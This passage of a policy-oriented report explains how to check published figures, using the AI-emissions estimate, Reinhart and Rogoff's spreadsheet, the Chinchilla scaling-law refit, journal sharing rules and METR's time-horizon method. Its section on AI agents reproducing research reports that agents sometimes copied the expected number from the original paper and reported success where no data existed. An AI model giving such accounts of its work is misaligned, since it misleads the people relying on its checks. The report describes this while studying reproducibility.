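| Time on a machine with eight P100 graphics processors | 3,263 runs × 84 hours | 274,120 hours |
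| Electricity for the machine | × 1.515 kilowatts | about 415,000 kWh |
| Electricity including cooling and other overheads | × 1.58 | about 656,000 kWh |
| Emissions at the US average | × 0.954 pounds per kWh | about 626,000 pounds, or 284 tonnes |

The error is in the second row, which uses the 84 hours needed to train the large Transformer, although the search saved computation by testing its candidates on a much smaller task. Nearly two years after the original estimate, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues corrected it in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021). They found it 18.7 times too high, even assuming the same average data centre and older processors as Strubell and colleagues. Dividing 284 tonnes by 18.7 gives about 15 tonnes, roughly a quarter of one car's lifetime emissions.

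Google had also used more efficient processors in a more efficient data centre, which lowered the figure by a further factor of about 4.7. The search as Google ran it used about 7.5 megawatt-hours and emitted 3.2 tonnes, so the original estimate was about 88 times too high. In a later paper, Patterson and colleagues put the emissions from training a medium-sized model of the resulting design at 2.4 kilograms. As an estimate of those training emissions, the five-cars figure is nearly 120,000 times too high.

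The correction's own weakness is that its energy figures came from Google's internal measurements and most of its authors worked at Google, including one who had led the search. But outsiders could have doubted the original estimate without those measurements. Strubell and colleagues also reported that the search took 32,623 hours on one of Google's TPU v2 processors. Comparing this with 274,120 hours on eight P100s implies that one TPU did the work of 67 P100s, although its peak speed was only a few times higher.

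AI's emissions are still not negligible. Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, emitted 552 tonnes, nearly as much as ten cars over their lifetimes. The headline was badly wrong about the models in the 2019 study and too low for GPT-3, trained a year later. A usable record of such a figure has to include the model, hardware, data centre and date, and whether the figure covers one training run or a whole search.

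An official who traced the five-cars figure to its table would have learned that it described a search. The official could then have quoted it accurately as 284 tonnes for that search, although the figure would still have been 88 times too high. Tracing a number establishes where it came from and what it is supposed to mean, but a well-documented number can still contain a calculation error. The economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff used real data to calculate an average growth rate for heavily indebted countries, but their spreadsheet formula left out five countries. A reader who followed every citation would have arrived at the same wrong average.

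## Re-running the original calculation

Reinhart and Rogoff's missing countries were discovered when someone else tried to reproduce the averages. A checker can either run the original code, including any mistakes in it, or write new code from the description in the paper. Writing new code takes longer, but the new code is less likely to contain the same mistakes.

### The procedure

Suppose an official wants to check Erben and colleagues' figure of four- to five-fold yearly growth in training compute.

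1. Obtain the materials: the list of models with a date and a compute figure for each, the code that fits the trend, and the instructions for running it. Databases of AI models change as researchers add entries, so the official needs the version that the authors used.
2. Fix the software environment, which means installing the same versions of the programming language and its add-on packages, and using the same starting value for any random numbers.
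3. Run the code from the rawest data available, and write down every change needed to make it work.
4. Compare each result with the published one, using a tolerance chosen in advance.
5. Find the cause of each mismatch.

| Cause of mismatch | What it could look like in the compute trend |
|---|---|
| Rounding | The code gives 4.6-fold growth and the paper prints "about five-fold" |
| Missing data | The paper reports more models than the shared file contains |
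| Coding error | The code skips the last rows of the file |
| Undocumented choice | The authors dropped models with uncertain compute figures and did not mention it |

Software problems can stop a re-run before it produces a result to compare. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, worked with the shared files of 54 papers and often found that packages were missing or that the code referred to folders on the original author's computer.

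### A spreadsheet on debt and growth

In *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), Reinhart and Rogoff sorted 20 advanced economies, year by year, into four groups by public debt as a share of GDP. From 1946 to 2009, average annual growth was between 2.8% and 4.1% in the three groups with lower debt, and −0.1% in the group with debt above 90% of GDP.

Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried repeatedly to reproduce these averages and failed. One of his professors, Robert Pollin, assumed for about a month that Herndon had made the mistake, according to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013). Reinhart and Rogoff had posted their debt and growth data online with full notes on sources. But the files did not specify which series, years and methods the paper had used, as Herndon, Ash and Pollin explain in *Does high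 public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (2013). Herndon asked for the working spreadsheet and received it on 4 April 2013, more than three years after the paper first circulated, and the critique was online eleven days later.

The spreadsheet gave roughly the published figures, so the result reproduced in the narrow sense. The three economists found the problems when they read the formulas.

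One problem was a coding error. A formula averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of 30 to 49, which dropped Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Only Belgium's omission affected the high-debt group, because Austria and Denmark never had debt that high and the spreadsheet already left out the high-debt years of Australia and Canada.

Separately, the calculation excluded years just after the Second World War when Australia, Canada and New Zealand had debt above 90% of GDP. On average, their economies grew during those years. The calculation included the same period for the United States, whose economy shrank in three of the four years.

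The weighting also affected the result. Reinhart and Rogoff averaged growth over each country's high-debt years, then averaged the country figures. Britain's 19 high-debt years, with average growth of 2.4%, therefore counted as much as New Zealand's one remaining year, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%. That figure was also miscopied into the summary sheet as −7.9%.

| Calculation for debt above 90% of GDP, 1946–2009 | Average growth |
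|---|---|
| All available data, every year counted equally | 2.2% |
| With the spreadsheet error only | 1.9% |
| With the excluded years only | 1.9% |
| With equal weight for each country only | 1.9% |
| With the excluded years and equal country weights | 0.3% |
| With those two and the spreadsheet error | 0.0% |
| With all three and the copying error | −0.1% |

The famous spreadsheet error accounted for little of the fall in the average. Most of it came from the combination of excluded years and country weights. The exclusions left New Zealand with a single terrible year, and the weighting then made that year a seventh of the average.

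Reinhart and Rogoff conceded the coding error on the day they received the critique. In their first statement, *Reinhart and Rogoff Respond to Criticism*, they called it a "regrettable slip" and said it did not significantly affect the paper's central message. Their longer reply, *Reinhart and Rogoff: Responding to Our Critics* (2013), denied that they had excluded data selectively. They had also left out Spain's data for the 1960s, when the country had low debt and grew fast, and including it would have strengthened their case. They also quoted the econometrician James Hamilton, who saw no obvious advantage in the critics' weighting method.

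Reinhart and Rogoff had a case for weighting each country equally, however many years of data it contributed. Herndon and colleagues acknowledge that 19 consecutive years in one country may not deserve 19 times the weight of a single year in another. The 2010 paper's failure to explain this choice is harder to defend, because one year in New Zealand could change the result so much.

Reinhart and Rogoff (2013) published a formal correction, *Errata*, in May. Fixing the formula put average growth in the high-debt group at 0.3%. Restoring the missing New Zealand years raised it to 2.0% or 1.0%, depending on which of two data series they used for that country. Reinhart and Rogoff preferred medians, which extreme years affect less. Their original medians were 2.9% for countries with debt of 60–90% of GDP and 1.6% for those above 90%. The correction raised the median for the high-debt group to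 2.5% with one New Zealand series and 1.9% with the other, which reduced the gap between the groups from 1.3 points to between 0.4 and 1.0. The critics mention only the 0.4-point gap, although their own averages for the two groups, 3.2% and 2.2%, also differ by a full point.

In the re-run, high debt still went with somewhat slower growth, but growth no longer collapsed suddenly once debt passed 90%. Neither calculation shows that debt slows growth, since recessions also push debt up.

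The harm the mistake did is much less certain. A 2013 budget plan by the Republican congressman Paul Ryan cited the paper as its only evidence on how high debt affects growth. George Osborne, Britain's finance minister, and Olli Rehn, the European Commission's senior economic official, also cited the work. Krugman (2013), in *The Excel Depression*, asked whether a coding error had destroyed the economies of the Western world. But the citations show only that politicians found the paper useful. Greece, Ireland and Portugal cut spending under the terms of rescue loans, and governments that already wanted to cut could have found other arguments. Reinhart and Rogoff wrote that they had never advised Ryan and had long proposed writing down some debts. The paper gave supporters of austerity a memorable threshold, but they might have made the same choices without it.

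### A scaling law rebuilt from a figure

Reinhart and Rogoff eventually handed over their spreadsheet. In the next case the checkers had to recover the data from a picture.

Developers use scaling laws to predict how well a model will perform before they pay to train it, and forecasters use them to estimate what larger training runs could achieve. The best known comes from a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 language models to find the best way to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more training text. They named their final model Chinchilla. One of their three methods fitted this equation:

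L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text.
- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text.
- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from the limited amount of text. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these penalties shrink as N and D grow.

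Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so on a fixed compute budget a larger model must be trained on less text. The best model size is proportional to the compute budget raised to the power a, where a = β/(α + β). If α and β are equal, a is 0.5, and model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate.

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues did not have the original data, so they downloaded the original paper's PDF and converted one of its scatter plots into a file format that lists every point's position and colour. Each point's position gave a model's size and training compute, from which the amount of training text can be calculated, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 training runs, set aside five outliers and fitted the same equation to the other 240. Including the outliers did not change the main conclusions.

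The new fit differed most in the part for training text, where β rose from 0.28 to 0.37 and B from 411 to 2,085. For a model like Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the penalty for limited text is about 0.16 under the published equation and about 0.08 under the new one. The published fit overstated the benefit of more text, so it implied that developers should use roughly 70 tokens per parameter. The new fit implies about 20, as do DeepMind's other two methods, and DeepMind used that ratio for Chinchilla.

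Anyone could have noticed that disagreement between methods. The confidence intervals were a stronger clue, because they were far too narrow for an experiment of this size. Hoffmann and colleagues reported that a lay between 0.454 and 0.455, a range of 0.001. From 240 runs, Besiroglu and colleagues got an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, or roughly 50 times wider. Intervals shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so one 50 times narrower needs 50 × 50 = 2,500 times as many runs, and 240 × 2,500 is 600,000. DeepMind had probably trained fewer than 500 models. (The re-analysis contains a small mismatch of its own. It prints the sum as 240 × 2,116, which is about 508,000. The difference is rounding, since 2,116 is the square of 46 and the text rounds 46 up to 50. Either total is over a thousand times too many.)

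One of the DeepMind paper's lead authors later confirmed the cause. To fit the equation, a program adjusts the five unknowns step by step until the total error stops falling. The team had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. This made every improvement look tiny, so the program stopped before it reached the best fit. The confidence intervals came from repeating the fit on many random resamples of the data. Each repeat also stopped almost where it had started, so the results were nearly identical and the estimate looked extremely precise.

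The paper also rounded β, printing it as 0.28 where notes in its source files gave 0.2849. With 100 billion tokens of text, this rounding inflates the penalty for limited text by about 13%, and it explains most of the poor fit between the printed equation and the data.

DeepMind had trained Chinchilla at the ratio that the other methods supported, so the faulty equation did not affect the model itself. Besiroglu and colleagues list affected work that had used the equation: a study of the carbon footprint of training, a widely read essay on whether developers will run out of text, and several pieces by their own organisation, Epoch AI. One of the Epoch AI pieces had used it to put an upper limit on the compute needed to train a model that could replace human researchers.

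*Chinchilla Scaling*, a post on the software-engineering blog Shape of Code, extracted the points from the plot again and reported that the model sizes in the re-analysis were about 10% off. The blogger had read a dashed line as marking 40 billion parameters, but Besiroglu replied that it stood at about 39.5 billion, and a second panel of the same figure put it at 39.554 billion. On a logarithmic axis, this gap is enough to shift the smallest models by about 9%, so the evidence now favours the re-analysis's extraction. The post still lists "corrected" values, but they differ little from the re-analysis's, with α at 0.33 instead of 0.35 and β still at 0.37.

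Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that another of DeepMind's three methods gives wrong answers even on artificial data without noise. The method fixes a compute budget, trains models of several sizes on that budget, fits a parabola to their losses and takes the lowest point as the best size. Meta and DeepSeek are among the companies that have used it. When α and β differ, the true curve is lopsided, so the parabola's lowest point falls slightly to one side of the real minimum. With Chinchilla's published exponents, the error was at most about 4%.

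The error was much larger on real data. Czech and colleagues read the points off a figure in Meta's Llama 3 paper and got an exponent of 0.5368, which matches Meta's published 0.537. But the method overestimated the best amount of training text by about 60% compared with a direct fit of the full equation. For a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, that would waste 6.5% of the compute, or about $1.4 million. Most of the error seems to come from how Meta chose the model sizes to test, because the two methods nearly agreed once the researchers filtered out badly placed points. An official who re-ran Meta's calculation would have reproduced the published exponent without detecting the error.

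### What scaling-law papers leave out

Both re-analyses depended on outsiders being able to read individual points from the figures. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling and tallied what each one reported.

| Reported in the paper | Papers out of 51 |
|---|---|
| A scaling law with numbers | 45 |
| How the authors trained the models | 40 |
| What the variables in the equation mean | 36 |
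| How the authors evaluated the models | 29 |
| How they fitted the curve | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
| The models' scores or the saved models | 17 |

DeepMind's mistake was in the curve fitting, a step that 23 of the 51 papers do not describe. Another 15 leave out how parameters or compute were counted, although the counting method can change the conclusion. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that a model ten times larger needs about 5.5 times as much text, while the Chinchilla paper found that it needs ten times as much. Later work traced the disagreement to training settings and to which parameters each team had counted.

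Li and colleagues' checklist covers the equation, the training runs, the data taken from them and the fitting procedure. For a policy estimate, it would also help to ask how far the curve extends beyond the data. Only 13 of the papers trained any model with more than two billion parameters, and most papers that reported how many data points they used fitted their law to fewer than 50.

### Reproduction by AI agents

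Checking all this by hand is slow, but leaving it to AI can make the checks less reliable. In the largest experiment with human checkers, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues' *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (June 2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each a published social-science study to reproduce. Teams working without AI reproduced the results in 94% of cases, teams with ChatGPT as an assistant in 91%, and teams that left the work to ChatGPT in 37%. The human-only teams also found significantly more of the major coding errors than the assisted teams did.

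The 37% is out of date as a measure of what AI can do. According to the earlier working paper, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (2025), the sessions took place between February and November 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o. People in the AI-led teams were not allowed to read the article, the data or the original code. The result about errors deserves more attention, because every session included studies with coding errors that the organisers already knew about. Reinhart and Rogoff's formula ran without an error message but handled the data wrongly, and the AI-led teams did especially badly on code with this kind of error, according to *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026).

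Newer agents, which can install software and repair broken code on their own, are far better at reproducing published numbers. Alizadeh and colleagues set 221 tasks from their 54 papers. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the tasks right and reproduced 78% of the papers in full. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1% of the tasks right and reproduced 35.8% of the papers in full. Codex often failed because it could not get the code to run. In 2024, the best agent scored 19% on the hardest level of a comparable test. Except for ten tasks with missing data or code, the researchers included only results that came out the same all three times they ran the code themselves. The scores therefore measure how well the agents perform and cannot show how much of social science reproduces.

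On those ten tasks, the correct answer was that the result could not be reproduced, and both agents gave it every time. When they could read the original paper, Claude Code was right 63% of the time and Codex 90%, because the agents sometimes copied the expected number from the paper. When they were also told to look for defensible approaches that came closest to the paper's results, Claude Code scored 70% and Codex 60%. Ten tasks is a small sample, but an agent that reports a successful reproduction when the data do not exist is worse than no checker.

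Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, designed their test to prevent this kind of copying. They gave agents the data and a description of the methods for 48 papers, without the original code or results, and had them write the analysis from scratch. For the three best agents, the new estimates had the same sign as the published ones 85–91% of the time. The best agent's estimates fell within the original margin of error in more than 80% of cases. The most common cause of error was a method that the paper had not fully described. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) likewise attributes most of the remaining small mismatches it inspected to gaps in the original documentation.

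A government office could use AI agents to check an AI trend estimate. It would give an agent the data and the method but not the published figure, then compare the agent's result with that figure. A person should still read the original code, particularly the lines that decide which models and years enter the calculation. Agents can also try different decisions at those points, as *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) did for ten published studies.

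## Requiring authors to share code and data

A person or AI agent re-running a calculation depends on what its authors share. Academic journals have tried three ways to get authors to share a replication package (the data, code and instructions that let an outsider repeat an analysis). Some journals ask for the files, some require authors to deposit them as a condition of publication, and some appoint a data editor who runs the code before the article appears. Economists and political scientists have audited all three approaches.

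### Requests and unenforced rules

The *Journal of Money, Credit and Banking* began by requesting data and code from authors in the 1980s. Its editors told authors at submission to expect this request, then wrote to 92 of them. According to *Check the numbers* (2009), only 68 sent anything, and much of it was of little use. According to *Reproducibility in Management Science* (Fišar, Greiner and colleagues, 2023), economists assessed the first 54 studies under this policy and found that eight had enough material to attempt a reproduction, four of which reproduced without major problems.

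In 1996 the *Journal of Money, Credit and Banking* (JMCB) began requiring authors to deposit their data and code unless they could persuade the editor that it was infeasible. McCullough, McGeary and Harrison audited the archive in *Lessons from the JMCB Archive* (2006). Only 69 of 193 empirical papers had anything in it, according to a summary in Angry Bear's *Economics and Replicability*. After writing to authors, the auditors had enough material to try to reproduce 62 papers, and they succeeded with 14. That is 23% of the attempts and about 8% of the 186 papers left after excluding those with proprietary data or unavailable software.

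About 74% of authors sent something when an editor wrote to them, but only 36% followed a rule that nobody enforced. McCullough and colleagues still thought an archive was better than the alternatives and recommended ways to make it work. The editors adopted a few new procedures but ignored most of the recommendations. A follow-up, *Got Replicability?*, found that the new procedures were not working either.

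The *American Economic Review* went further in 2004, when its editor, Ben Bernanke, began requiring data and code after outsiders had failed to reproduce several of its articles. Other leading journals followed. In *Is Economics Research Replicable?*, Chang and Li (2015) tried to reproduce 67 articles on the American economy published in 13 journals between 2008 and 2013. They defined success generously, so that if an article estimated that a dollar of government spending raised output by two dollars, any result above one dollar counted as a success.

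Even so, Chang and Li reproduced only 22 of the 67 papers without help. With help from the papers' authors, they reproduced 29 of 59, after excluding eight papers that used confidential data or software they did not have. They answered the question in their title with "Usually Not" in the 2015 subtitle and changed this to "Often Not" in the version published in 2022.

Among articles with public data, Chang and Li reproduced 23 of 35 (66%) from journals that required authors to deposit code and data, and 6 of 26 (23%) from journals that did not. Much of the difference came from missing files, since they obtained packages for 29 of the 35 and 11 of the 26. The rule may not explain the whole difference, because authors choose where to submit, and careful ones may not mind journals that demand their code. Compliance was also incomplete, as Chang and Li could not find the required files for six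 of the 35 articles.

### Checks before publication

The *Quarterly Journal of Political Science* had required code since 2005, but its staff did not start running it until September 2012. In *Lessons from a Decade of Replications*, Eubank reports on the first 24 empirical papers they checked. Only four replication packages needed no changes, and in 14 the authors' own code gave results that differed from those in the paper. If the journal had only required authors to deposit their code, all 14 packages would have gone online uncorrected.

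The American Economic Association (AEA) has the most thorough arrangement. It pays a data editor, Lars Vilhuber, whose lab re-runs the packages for all its journals before final acceptance. The lab now handles about 400 articles a year and has written 4,470 reports on roughly 2,791 manuscripts, according to the AEA Data Editor's *Impacts of AEA data editing*. When authors cannot publish their data, the AEA's *Data and Code Availability Policy* requires them to publish the code, document the source of the data, keep the data and code for at least five years, and give reasonable help to anyone trying to reproduce the results.

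*Management Science*, a business journal, uses a check that takes less work. Since 2019 it has required packages of code and data, and volunteer editors confirm that each one is complete and try to run the code, but they do not compare the output with the article. Fišar and colleagues recruited more than 700 reviewers to test articles from before and after the change. When sharing was voluntary, authors supplied packages for only 42 of 334 articles, and reviewers could fully or largely reproduce about 7% of all articles. Under the new policy, they could do so for 68%.

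Most of the gain came from more articles having packages. Among articles with a package, the success rate rose from 55% to 68%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the earlier volunteers were unusual, since more than half came from behavioural economics and none from finance, where data are often proprietary. When reviewers could get the data and run the software, they reproduced 95% of articles under the policy, up from 76% before it. Fišar and colleagues caution that attitudes to sharing may have changed even without the policy, and that older code may fail because software has changed since it was written.

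Reviewers could not get some or all of the data in 88% of the failures under the policy, while only 4% of the failures produced results that differed from the article. AI estimates often rely on companies' private data, so a rule that covered only code would not address the larger problem of access to data.

*Scaling Reproducibility* (2026) used an AI-assisted system to re-run 384 studies from the three leading political science journals. The share that fully reproduced rose from 29.6% to 79.8% after the journals adopted a joint transparency policy. The system reproduced 237 of the 251 studies that had an accessible replication package.

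### Errors that survive a data editor

*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent test of articles from journals with strong rules. Small teams re-ran the analyses in 110 articles that 12 leading journals published in 2022 and 2023. All 12 required authors to share data and code, and nine also ran their own checks, according to the 2024 working paper, *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability*. The teams repaired broken file paths and installed missing software without counting either as a failure. They reproduced the results of about 85% of the articles.

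They also found coding errors in about a quarter of the articles. Some did not affect the conclusions, but others were serious, such as large numbers of duplicated observations or a mislabeled variable for who received the treatment. An editor who only compares the output with the printed tables can miss these errors, so somebody also has to read the code, as with Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet.

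The true error rate is probably higher, because only about 30% of the packages included the raw data and the code that cleaned it. If an author dropped the wrong rows before saving the shared file, a checker who started from that file could not detect the mistake.

The teams then varied the analysis in ways they considered reasonable. Of the estimates that were statistically significant (hard to explain by chance alone), 72% stayed significant and kept the same sign. When teams changed how they measured the outcome, only 45% did. More experienced teams found less robust results, so the 72% would probably have been lower if all the teams had been as experienced.

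Brodeur and colleagues describe the sample as highly selective because it comes from leading journals with strong sharing rules and most teams chose their article from a shortlist. The 85% figure may therefore be an upper bound for the two fields.

| Arrangement | Articles | Reproduced | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouragement only | *Management Science*, 2018–19 | 7% | Fišar and colleagues |
| Deposit rule, barely enforced | *Journal of Money, Credit and Banking*, 1996–2002 | 8% | McCullough and colleagues |
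| Deposit rule, partly enforced | Economics articles with public data, 2008–13 | 66% | Chang and Li |
| Deposit rule and completeness check | *Management Science* after the 2019 policy | 68%, or 95% where reviewers had the data and software | Fišar and colleagues |
| Deposit rule, with checks at most journals | 12 leading journals, 2022–23 | 85% | Brodeur and colleagues |

These percentages are only roughly comparable, because the auditors defined success differently and studied different fields and decades. But the gap between the second row and the last three is too large for differing definitions to explain easily. A government that wants usable packages should assign someone to check them.

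### The SCORE reproducibility study

SCORE, the American programme whose definitions appear in the first section, drew claims from about 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals, covering fields from criminology to marketing. It involved 865 researchers and had funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Separate SCORE studies tested robustness and replication.

For the reproducibility study, Miske and colleagues took 600 of the papers and looked for their data and code. Data were available for 24%, and both data and code for 20%. They then had independent analysts attempt 143 papers, with these results from the Center for Open Science:

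| What the analysts had | Reproduced at least approximately | Reproduced exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Original data and code | 91% | 77% |
| A dataset they had to rebuild from public sources | 38% | 11% |
| All 143 papers | 74% | 54% |

The comparison cannot show that sharing makes research more reliable, because nobody assigned authors at random to share or withhold their files. Authors may be more careful when they expect others to read their code, but authors who are already careful may also be more likely to share. Journals in economics and political science require files more often than other journals do, and some also check the results before publication.

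The analysts' tasks also differed. Without the original code, an analyst working from census records has to guess which households the author excluded, and one wrong guess can prevent an exact match. Much of the drop from 77% to 11% could come from papers that describe sound analyses too vaguely.

A journal could tell these explanations apart by fully checking a random selection of accepted papers, then comparing the errors that outsiders later find in the checked and unchecked papers. Meanwhile, WesternU reports that the proportion of SCORE's journals requiring authors to share data rose from 27% in 2018 to 52% in 2025.

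### The Imperial College epidemic model

Governments sometimes act on a model before any outsider can run it. On 16 March 2020, a team led by Neil Ferguson at Imperial College London published a report estimating that Covid-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody took any precautions. A week later, the British government told people to stay at home. The report was an important part of the evidence, though ministers' advisers also had results from other modelling groups.

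The report came without its code. Ferguson said on 22 March that the program was "thousands of lines of undocumented C", a programming language, and that he had written it more than 13 years earlier to study influenza. The team released a tidied version in late April, with help from programmers at Microsoft and GitHub. Users soon reported that it could give different results from the same random seed, the starting value that should make a simulation repeatable. Some critics wanted governments to disregard the model. Its defenders replied that the results were meant to be averages over many random runs. This is a fair answer about the averages, but it does not excuse a program that is hard to debug.

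Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, then tested it under CODECHECK, a scheme in which an independent person runs a paper's code and issues a certificate. By early June he had reproduced the report's main results, with most differences below 5%. This made it very unlikely that the published figures were copying errors or flukes of one random run. He used the public version, so his findings also suggested that the tidying had not changed the results much.

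Eglen's check did not test the team's assumptions, such as that each infected person would infect about 2.4 others at the start of the epidemic and that 0.9% of infected people would die. In a study published in 2021, Edeling and colleagues varied the model's inputs and found that the model could magnify uncertainty in the most important inputs by up to 300%. Nobody could compare the 510,000 with the number of people who actually died, because it was an estimate for an epidemic to which nobody reacted.

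The certificate arrived about ten weeks after the decision. Waiting for it would have been reckless when infections were doubling every few days, but the team could have posted the untidy code with the report. Policymakers writing AI rules seldom face such short deadlines. The European Commission has had more than a year since Erben and colleagues advised it to raise the compute threshold, ample time to re-run a growth-rate estimate.

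### A replication package for an AI trend estimate

Vilhuber and Sachdev's *Code and Data for: Report for 2024 by the AEA Data Editor* (2025) is a small working example of a code and data package. It has separate folders for data, programs and tables, plus a file of instructions and a licence. A package for an estimate of how fast training compute is growing needs the same basic parts and a few additional ones.

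1. Instructions, usually in a file called README. They list the software to install, the order in which to run the scripts, the expected running time and the script behind each published number. The AEA Data Editor and colleagues at other journals have shared a template since 2020.
2. A frozen copy of the dataset, with a date and version number. It has one row per AI model, giving the developer, release date and training compute. A link to a live database is no substitute.
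3. The evidence for each compute figure. The package should state whether the developer reported the figure or someone estimated it, and give the source, the inputs and a range of error. For Llama 3.1 405B, the inputs would be 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, and 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion gives the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP mentioned earlier.
4. The rule for including models, and a list of those left out with a reason for each. A trend through "notable" models depends heavily on who decides what is notable.
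5. Code that runs from the rawest data to the published number without manual steps. If someone deletes rows in a spreadsheet before the code starts, a checker cannot distinguish a decision from a slip.
6. The software versions and random seeds.
7. The full output, with unrounded estimates, confidence intervals and the number of models used. DeepMind's rounded exponent shows why the extra digits matter. A log of the authors' own run helps as well, but it is weaker evidence than an outsider's run.
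8. For trends in capability, each model's score on each task, with the date and the test setup. An average score hides changes in the mix of tasks.
9. A statement about any data the authors cannot publish. It should identify who holds the data, how a checker can apply for access and how long the holder will keep them.
10. A licence that permits reuse, a permanent address in a public archive, and a list of corrections since the first release.

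If the authors will not share everything, an official should press hardest for the frozen dataset, the evidence behind it and the inclusion rule. A competent analyst can rewrite the code for a trend line in an afternoon, but cannot work out which models the authors dropped.

The median reviewer in the *Management Science* project spent four hours checking a complete package. At that pace, a government office could reasonably have one analyst run the package and another read the code before the estimate goes into a draft rule.

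## Testing other reasonable analyses of the same data

With a complete replication package, a checker can change the analysis as well as repeat it. Even when the arithmetic behind a figure is correct, the figure can depend on decisions that another competent analyst would have made differently. A robustness check measures how much the figure changes when those decisions change.

The checker first reads the code from the raw data to the published number and lists every point where the authors had a choice, such as which cases to include, how to treat extreme values, how to weight the cases and what shape of curve to fit. For each choice, the checker adds the alternatives that a specialist would defend before seeing the results. Without that condition, an opponent of a rule could make any estimate look unreliable by adding analyses that nobody takes seriously.

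The checker then varies the choices one at a time, and afterwards in combination. Three choices with two, three and four options make 24 analyses. Two choices can affect the result far more together than separately, as the excluded years and the country weights did in Reinhart and Rogoff's average. A usable report gives the lowest, median and highest results, the share of analyses that support the conclusion, and the choice that changes the result most.

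*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), SCORE's robustness study, tested one claim from each of 100 studies by having at least five analysts per claim independently reanalyse the original data. Other researchers judged whether the new methods were statistically appropriate. Only 34% of the reanalyses found an effect within 0.05 standard deviations of the published one, and 57% found one within 0.2. But 74% reached the same conclusion as the original study, while 24% found no effect or an unclear one, and 2% found the opposite effect.

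The direction of a finding held up much more often than its size. The 74% is somewhat reassuring for an official who needs to know only whether something is rising. The 34% is more relevant to a rule with a numerical threshold, because such a rule depends on size. These percentages come from social and behavioural science and may not hold for AI estimates, but there is little reason to expect AI estimates to do better, since their methods are newer.

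### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, publishes one of the best-known measures of AI progress, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR's formula predicts a stated success rate, usually 50%. Models are usually much faster than people at the tasks they can do, so a four-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for four hours.

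The suite that METR used in March 2026 has about 230 tasks, mostly in software and research. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR times skilled professionals on the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates how long it would take. Each model attempts each task, typically eight times, and each attempt either passes or fails. The tasks fall into about 80 families of similar tasks, and METR gives each task in a large family less weight so that no family dominates.

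METR fits this curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

- p is the predicted chance of success on a task, and t is the time the task takes a person.
- h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the part in brackets is zero and p is 0.5.
- β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

A program finds the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t then gives the 80% horizon, h(1/4)^(1/β). If h is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is about 71 minutes when β is 0.6 and 3 hours when β is 1. Two models with the same headline figure, h, can therefore differ a good deal in how long a task a user could give them with some confidence.

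METR estimates uncertainty by drawing random samples of families, tasks and attempts, refitting the curve each time and reporting the range. The ranges are wide. An earlier note by one of the original paper's main authors at METR gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The author had "no idea" whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

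### METR's audit of its own method

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the fitting program. The program penalized steep slopes, a common way to keep estimates stable, but the penalty made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less. METR then looked for other analysis choices that could change the estimates.

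One choice in the analysis was the shape of the curve. The logistic curve above predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail at them. To fit those failures, the program flattens the whole curve, which moves the 50% point towards longer tasks. METR demonstrated this by altering the results of Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model at the time, so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon then fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

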